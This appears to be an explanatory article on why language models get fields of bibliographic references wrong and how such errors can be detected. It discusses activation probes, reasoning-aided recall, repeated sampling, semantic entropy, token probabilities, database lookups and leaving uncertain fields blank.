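Two right and four wrong candidates make eight right-wrong pairs. The output probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of them, while the probe ranked it higher in all eight. The error closely resembles a near miss, because two things share a name and the model gives one the other's manufacturer. Yet the model's activations favoured the right answer once the model was given it.

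The probe beat every output-based ranking for all three models and all four question types. It beat the best of them by an average of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, it ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

The probe could be using something other than the stored fact. The added answers came from a data set, while the wrong ones came from the model, so they may differ in style. Showing the model a candidate also makes the task easier, since the name "Volvo Buses" can bring up facts about the company that "B58" does not. The model would still be using stored knowledge, but it would reach that knowledge from the answer rather than the question.

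Calderon and colleagues found the same kind of asymmetry in commercial models. Most models were worse at questions that gave the answer and asked for the subject, but the gap disappeared when they could choose from several options. The team also compared facts from the most and least visited Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored but only 63.3% of the rare ones. For this model, frequency seems to affect retrieval more than storage, at least for facts in Wikipedia.

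None of this has been shown for the fields of a reference. Book authors are the closest case, and a model is much less likely to have stored a journal article's page range. The method would be easy to apply to references. For papers whose venue the model always gets wrong, researchers could give it the true venue and several plausible wrong ones, then test whether its activations rank the true one first.

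### How reasoning helps recall

Reasoning helps models produce some of these stored answers. In Calderon and colleagues' test, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most about 20% of the facts they hadn't stored.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Thinking to Recall*. They tested models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, mostly on simple questions that need no chain of deductions. In one experiment, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single "Let me think" helped less, so the extra length must matter. Each additional token gives the model more computation before it answers.

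The content of the reasoning helped as well. The researchers extracted the facts the model recalled while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave it the rest with reasoning switched off. The model did better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. For example, it couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but it could after seeing a list of the first nine. When it was given filler text instead, it answered with the seventh king.

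Gekhman and colleagues compare this to priming in human memory, in which one idea makes related ideas easier to recall. The list of kings might also have helped by ruling out nine wrong answers. In a reference, the fields already written could help the model both recall the right record and narrow the choice of values.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that language models don't do their best reasoning by default on questions that require recall, and that training them with rewards for correct answers can improve their access to stored facts.

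Recalled facts can also mislead. Gekhman and colleagues used a search tool to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On the harder set of questions, 41.4% of final answers were right when all the recalled facts were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Hard questions explain part of this gap, since they produce more wrong facts and more wrong answers. The gap shrank but remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. That comparison may still overstate the effect, because it relies on the slope of a line fitted to noisy success rates, and noise flattens such a line even if wrong facts do no harm.

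## Detecting which parts of an answer are unreliable

Most users can't read a commercial model's activations, so they have to check an answer using the answer itself, further answers to the same question, outside records such as library databases, and sometimes the token probabilities. These checks are fairly good at catching references to papers that don't exist, but much worse at finding which part of a reference to a real paper is wrong.

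### What a checked field reveals about the others

The cheapest approach is to verify one field and infer the rest. In the benchmark by Rao and Callison-Burch, whose models could search the web, the author was wrong in 8.9% of entries, the title in 19.4% and both in 6.3%. The title's error rate when the author is right is therefore:

P(title wrong | author right) = (0.194 − 0.063) / 0.911 ≈ 0.14

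A wrong author raises the chance of a wrong title from 19% to 71%, but a right author lowers it only to 14%. The rate for entries with the right author is close to the overall rate because they make up 91% of all entries. Even if every entry with a wrong author also had a wrong title, the same overall rate would mean that 11.5% of entries with the right author had a wrong title.

Without search, the pattern can reverse. In the nine-model test, Qwen2.5-32B got 84% of author lists and 54.2% of titles wrong. Its total of 10.5% appears to count only references with every field right. If so, it limits how often the title could have been wrong when the author list was right, and how often when it was wrong.

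| | Models with search | Qwen2.5-32B without search |
|---|---|---|
| Author wrong | 8.9% | 84.0% |
| Title wrong, all references | 19.4% | 54.2% |
| Title wrong when the author is wrong | 71% | 58–65% |
| Title wrong when the author is right | 14% | At most 34% |

Qwen gets most author lists wrong, so a wrong list is only weak evidence that the title is wrong too. A correct list is much stronger evidence that the title is correct.

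The figures for models with search also depend on how the benchmark worked. The prompt included the first author's surname, so a model could get the author field right by copying it. A wrong author was therefore a sign that something unusual had happened, such as a failed search. Most of the title errors were partial matches, often with only minor formatting differences.

A correct value in a field that is often wrong can be stronger evidence that the rest of the answer is right than a correct value in a more reliable field. In the same benchmark, the DOI was wrong or missing about twice as often as the venue, and 98% of the wrong venues came with a wrong DOI. As a result, the venue was wrong in less than 1% of entries with the right DOI. Author lists are an exception, since Topaz and colleagues found that only about half were right even when an identifier led to the cited paper. But a user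 with a working DOI can copy the authors from its record.

Rao and Callison-Burch suggest checking the author, venue and year, which they consider enough to detect an entry that describes the wrong paper. Such entries were rare. Based on their figures on joint errors, at least one of the three fields was wrong in only 14% to 16% of entries, while 49% of entries had some error. The check would therefore miss at least two-thirds of the faulty entries, including those where only the issue number or the pages were wrong.

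### Asking the model again

A user can also test a reference by asking the model about it again. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, had six models list five titles on each of 200 computer science topics. They searched the web for each exact title and counted those with no results as invented. For each title, they then asked the same model in three separate sessions who wrote it, and had the model rate how much the author lists overlapped. The lists should match if the model learned the paper's authors in training and vary if it is inventing them.

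GPT-4 had invented 47% of its titles. The overlap score distinguished real titles from invented ones with an AUC of 0.88. Asking ten times whether the title existed worked equally well for GPT-4, with an AUC of 0.89 for the best wording. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, the question about authors worked better. Neither method worked well for the smaller Llama 2 models.

Those models are long out of date, but the method's failures are still informative. GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making". All three times, it named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real book *Introduction to Operations Research*. Another invented title, "Enterprise Modeling: Tackling Business Challenges with the 4EM Approach", got a perfect score and closely resembles the title of a real book on 4EM. In both cases, the real book that the near-miss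 title resembled may have supplied a stable answer.

The test used agreement about the authors only as evidence that the title was real, and didn't check whether the named authors were correct. Agrawal and colleagues suggest also asking about the year or venue, but point out that a paper can appear as a preprint, at a conference and in a journal, so two different answers can both be right.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested repetition on newer models and at a much larger scale. Ten models without search produced 69,557 references, and each model received every request three times.

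| Where the reference appeared | Share matched to a real publication |
|---|---|
| In one of a model's three runs | 28.6% |
| In two or three of the runs | 88.9% |
| In the output of one model | 16.5% |
| In the output of two models | 87.4% |
| In the output of three or more models | 95.6% |

These differences are large, and the check requires no database, but a matching reference can still be wrong. Naser's score gives up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. A match needs only 80 points, so a reference with the right title and year but entirely false authors still matches. The venue, volume and pages don't count. Keeping only repeated references should therefore remove most invented papers, but it can leave many near misses.

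Some of the difference may also come from wording. Of the references Naser classed as hallucinated, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79 points. In a follow-up check of 75 references in that range, an AI model with web search judged 71 to be real. A slightly garbled title is less likely to reach 80 points and less likely to recur in the same form. Repetition may therefore partly distinguish accurately worded titles from garbled ones, as well as real papers from invented ones.

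Agreement between models is weaker evidence if the models are closely related. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano shared 54% of the titles that either produced, compared with between 15% and 25% for most pairs of models.

Naser also trained a classifier on the text of the references alone, using features such as the number of authors, the year and title length. Its AUC was 0.88, and averaged 0.83 for models left out of its training. Only 5% of the unmatched references contained "et al.", compared with 22% of the matched ones. The classifier's score may be inflated because models often repeat popular references, so the same ones may have appeared in both training and testing. Even so, the score is close to those of the probes for separate citation fields, which adds to the suspicion that those probes partly rely on surface features of the text.

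### Measuring agreement on one field

Comparing answers word for word can exaggerate disagreement, because "NeurIPS" and "Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems" are the same venue. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, introduced a measure that avoids this. The method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates how widely the answers are spread across the groups. In its simplest form, the entropy is:

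H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Suppose a user asks ten times where a paper appeared, and the model answers ICML six times, NeurIPS three times and ICLR once. The entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they all differed. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than token-level confidence in both short answers and longer texts.

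Entropy has to be computed separately for each field of a reference. If the method compares whole references, two that differ only in page range can be put in different groups, and the result doesn't show which field is uncertain.

Text already in the context also affects a resampled answer. In the earlier made-up example, a model that had already written "Webber" instead of "Fader" got the journal wrong 90% of the time. Resampling only the journal, with "Webber" still in the text, could therefore give a stable but wrong answer. It is safer to ask about each field in a new session and provide only the title.

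Agreement between repeated answers is stronger evidence for some fields than for others. A model that guesses evenly among three recent years will give the same year in three sessions one time in nine. If it guesses evenly among 500 possible first pages, it will give the same page in three sessions only one time in 250,000. Three matching page numbers are therefore much better evidence than three matching years that the model isn't guessing at random, though the page number could still be wrong.

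*SelfCheck-Eval* describes a method that scores every token, so it could in principle point to a single doubtful surname. One of its modules counts how often each token of an answer appears in that answer and the other samples combined:

p(token) = (count + 1) / (total tokens + vocabulary size)

Suppose there are 11 answers with 20 tokens each and 60 different tokens in all. A surname that appears once in every answer scores 12/280, or 4.3%, while one that appears only in the answer under test scores 2/280, or 0.7%. The module also pools tokens with very similar meanings, which makes sense for synonyms but could hide a disagreement between neighbouring years or closely related journals.

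### Token probabilities for each field

Sampling multiplies the computation needed for every answer. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of detection methods, notes that semantic entropy always requires several samples. Token probabilities are available from the first answer, if the service provides them.

Multiplying the token probabilities of a field penalises long fields. An author list of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, gets only 0.36, which is lower than a one-token year with a probability of 0.60. A geometric mean corrects for length and gives 0.95 for the author list, but it can hide one unreliable name. If 19 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the first token of one surname has 0.30, the mean is still 0.93. The lowest token probability in the field would be a better warning.

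A low probability doesn't always mean the model is unsure of the fact. The model might put 0.50 on "NeurIPS" and 0.45 on the first word of the conference's full name, and either would be correct. This problem is less common with years because there are fewer ways to write them.

High probabilities can mislead too, because each depends on what the model has already written. GPT-4.1 placed "Switch Transformers" at NeurIPS in 2023 and gave the volume as 36, which fits that conference and year. The volume could well have had a high probability, though it was wrong for the paper. Low probabilities should therefore be more useful for finding where an error began than for finding the later errors that follow from it.

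When a model's probabilities aren't available, the same overview suggests using a separate open model to calculate the entropy of the finished answer. This takes less computation than sampling, but it measures the open model's uncertainty, and the commercial model may reliably recall a paper that the open model can't.

### Mistakes that a model repeats

All these checks rely on the model being uncertain when it is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. A substitution caused by a strong association is not arbitrary, and the model may produce it every time. Cheang and colleagues found that answer probability was no better than chance at detecting errors of this kind, and that internal probes did only moderately well.

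*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) examines cases where Llama and Gemma models had the correct knowledge but answered wrongly. Many of these errors had high probability and low semantic entropy, while many correct answers had low certainty. A strict certainty threshold would therefore miss some errors and reject some correct answers.

Sampling temperature controls how much a model favours its most likely tokens, and lower values make its answers more uniform. *HACK* (2025) reports that Mistral models made confident errors at temperatures of both 1 and 0.5, with more at 0.5. The increase is partly a mathematical effect of lowering the temperature. If a model has two possible one-token answers with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 at a temperature of 1, those probabilities become 0.84 and 0.16 at 0.5. The samples then agree more often whether or not the likelier answer is right, so a check based on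 agreement should not use a low temperature.

A made-up example shows how much repeated sampling can help. Suppose a model knows the venues of 60 out of 100 papers. For another 30, it guesses evenly among ten venues, one of which is right. For the last 10, it always gives the venue of a more famous paper. If a user asks once about each paper, about 37 answers are wrong. If the user asks three times and accepts a venue only when all three answers agree, about 70 papers remain, and about 10 of them have the wrong venue. The error rate falls from 37% to 15%, but nearly all the remaining errors are substitutions from more famous papers. Requiring 100 matching answers instead of three would lower the error rate only to 14%.

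Asking other models may not help much either, because a famous paper is probably famous in their training text too. Asking about the suspected neighbour could help more. If a model gives the same journal, volume and page range for both papers, at least one reference must be wrong, because two papers can't occupy the same pages. Zhang and colleagues' detector for overshadowing compares the model's predictions with and without a word of the prompt, so it doesn't rely on disagreement either.

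### Looking the reference up

A database lookup can catch an error even if the model repeats it every time, but it has to compare every field. Misra and Udandarao (2026), in *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs*, tried three stages of checking on about 200 references. Searching for the exact title and first author caught about 65% of the hallucinated references but missed several partly correct ones. This stage accepts any reference whose title and first author match, even if the year or venue is wrong.

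Adding a search for similar records raised the share of hallucinated references caught to about 75%. Only 12% to 21% of each model's references were hallucinated, so this improvement amounts to roughly three references. In the last stage, a language model compared each reference with the candidate records. The combined method had a precision of about 80%, so about one in five of the references it flagged was a false alarm.

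A lookup can also fail because of an error in the checking process. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects an audit that reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 AI survey papers could not be traced. That figure did not hold up. The audit had taken references from PDF text, where lost spaces can break identifiers and table fragments can look like references. The corrected version never treats an unanswered query as evidence that a work doesn't exist.

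Rao and Callison-Burch also used lookups to repair references. Their tool, clibib, takes an identifier, web address or title and fetches a record from bibliographic databases without using a language model. In the one-stage version, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote new entries and could use both clibib and web search. This version repaired some kinds of error much more often than others.

| Original error | Number of fields | Repaired |
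|---|---|---|
| Missing | 1,877 | 49.2% |
| Partly correct | 564 | 47.5% |
| Fabricated | 315 | 18.1% |
| Substituted | 188 | 14.9% |

This is probably because the model chooses what to look up. An entry with a missing page range usually identifies the right paper, so the database can supply the pages. If the model has confused two papers, it may look up the wrong one and get back a complete, accurate record of that paper.

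Preprints may account for some of the difference too. The judge often labelled a preprint's DOI as substituted when the benchmark expected the DOI of the published version. A model that looks up the preprint will get the same DOI back. Some of the repairs may also not be due to the tool, because the models wrote every entry again and a second attempt can fix an error by chance.

The two-stage version kept the original entry. A program looked up the paper, and the model then merged the entry with the database record without doing any searching itself. Across all three models, the share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. Only 0.8% of the fields that had been right became wrong, compared with 4.8% in the one-stage version. For GPT-5, the share of substituted fields that were repaired rose from 15.1% to 57.1%.

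However, in the two-stage version, the program searched with the true paper's web address or DOI, taken from the benchmark's data. Substitutions became much easier to repair once the lookup started from the right paper, which supports the explanation for the one-stage results. The 78.3% figure is probably too optimistic for ordinary use, though, because a user who already has the DOI doesn't need a model to find the paper. In the one-stage version, where the models had to find the paper themselves, GPT-5 went from 46.1% fully correct entries to 69.2%, and Claude from 53.0% to 70.4%.

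The two-stage version fully repaired only 2 of the 14 entries in which the model had substituted at least three fields. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the databases lacked some of these papers. Their merging rule may also have contributed. They instructed the model to keep its own entry if its title didn't match the database's, on the assumption that the database had returned the wrong paper. If the model's entry describes the wrong paper, this rule leaves the error in place.

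The improvement may also be somewhat inflated because the correct answers in the benchmark came partly from the same database service as the repairs. Rao and Callison-Burch found larger gains in the three fields where they checked records against an independent index, which is evidence against substantial inflation. This evidence is limited because the index matched only 22 of the 250 papers on quantum computing.

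Databases don't cover everything. The tool returned a record for 88.9% of lookups overall and 81.8% of those for AI papers. When a record exists, copying it directly prevents a model from altering it. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a test by Szeider in which 82.7% of entries exported directly from DBLP, a computer science index, were perfect, compared with 28.2% of those produced by a model with web search alone.

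### Leaving a field blank

If a model can't verify a field, it can leave it out. Most tests of this ability measure whether a model declines to answer a question at all. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of knowledge across subjects such as law, health and software engineering, gives one point for a correct answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is in effect a guess rate:

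guess rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The guess rate covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. A model that gets 60% of all questions right and has a guess rate of 50% gives wrong answers to 20% of all questions.

The table gives results on version 1.1 of the test from late 2026. Most come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

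| Model | Guess rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Command A+ | 14% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort | About 69%, calculated from its accuracy and score |

Knowing more doesn't necessarily make a model guess less. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a guess rate of 11%, so it must have answered about 59% correctly and about 5% wrong. Fable gave about nine more correct answers per 100 questions than Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones.

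Guess rates can change quickly between models. On the original version of the test, the rate at maximum effort fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The newer GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%, but on version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy, so it isn't clear that it guesses more than GPT-6 Astra.

The guess rate is a poor measure of near misses because its denominator includes partial answers, but they don't count as wrong. Suppose a model fails on 100 questions, answering 50 wrongly and declining the other 50, so its guess rate is 50%. If 20 of the wrong answers had been partly right, the rate would be 30%, even if the other parts of those answers were false.

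A model should ideally be able to decline to give one part of a composite fact and still give the others. Suppose it has a 95% chance of getting each of a paper's title and first author right, an 80% chance for each of the journal and year, and a 20% chance for the pages. A correct field earns one point, a wrong one loses three, and a blank scores zero.

| What the model does | Expected score |
|---|---|
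| Fills in every field | −0.2 |
| Declines to answer | 0 |
| Leaves only the pages blank | 2.0 |

If the model can only answer in full or decline, it should decline, even though that withholds four fields that are probably right. Leaving out only the page numbers removes the main risk and keeps the useful part of the answer.

The lookup results also support leaving blanks. The tool repaired missing fields more than three times as often as substituted ones, and a blank also shows the user what to look up. Part of that difference arises because entries with missing fields more often identified the right paper, so replacing a wrong value with a blank wouldn't always make the entry as easy to repair.

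A system could decide which fields to omit by asking the model for each one several times and leaving out those on which the answers disagree. This would remove many guesses but keep any substitution the model repeats consistently. The title and first author need the most care, because a database can usually fill in the other fields if these two identify the right paper, but will use the wrong record if they don't.
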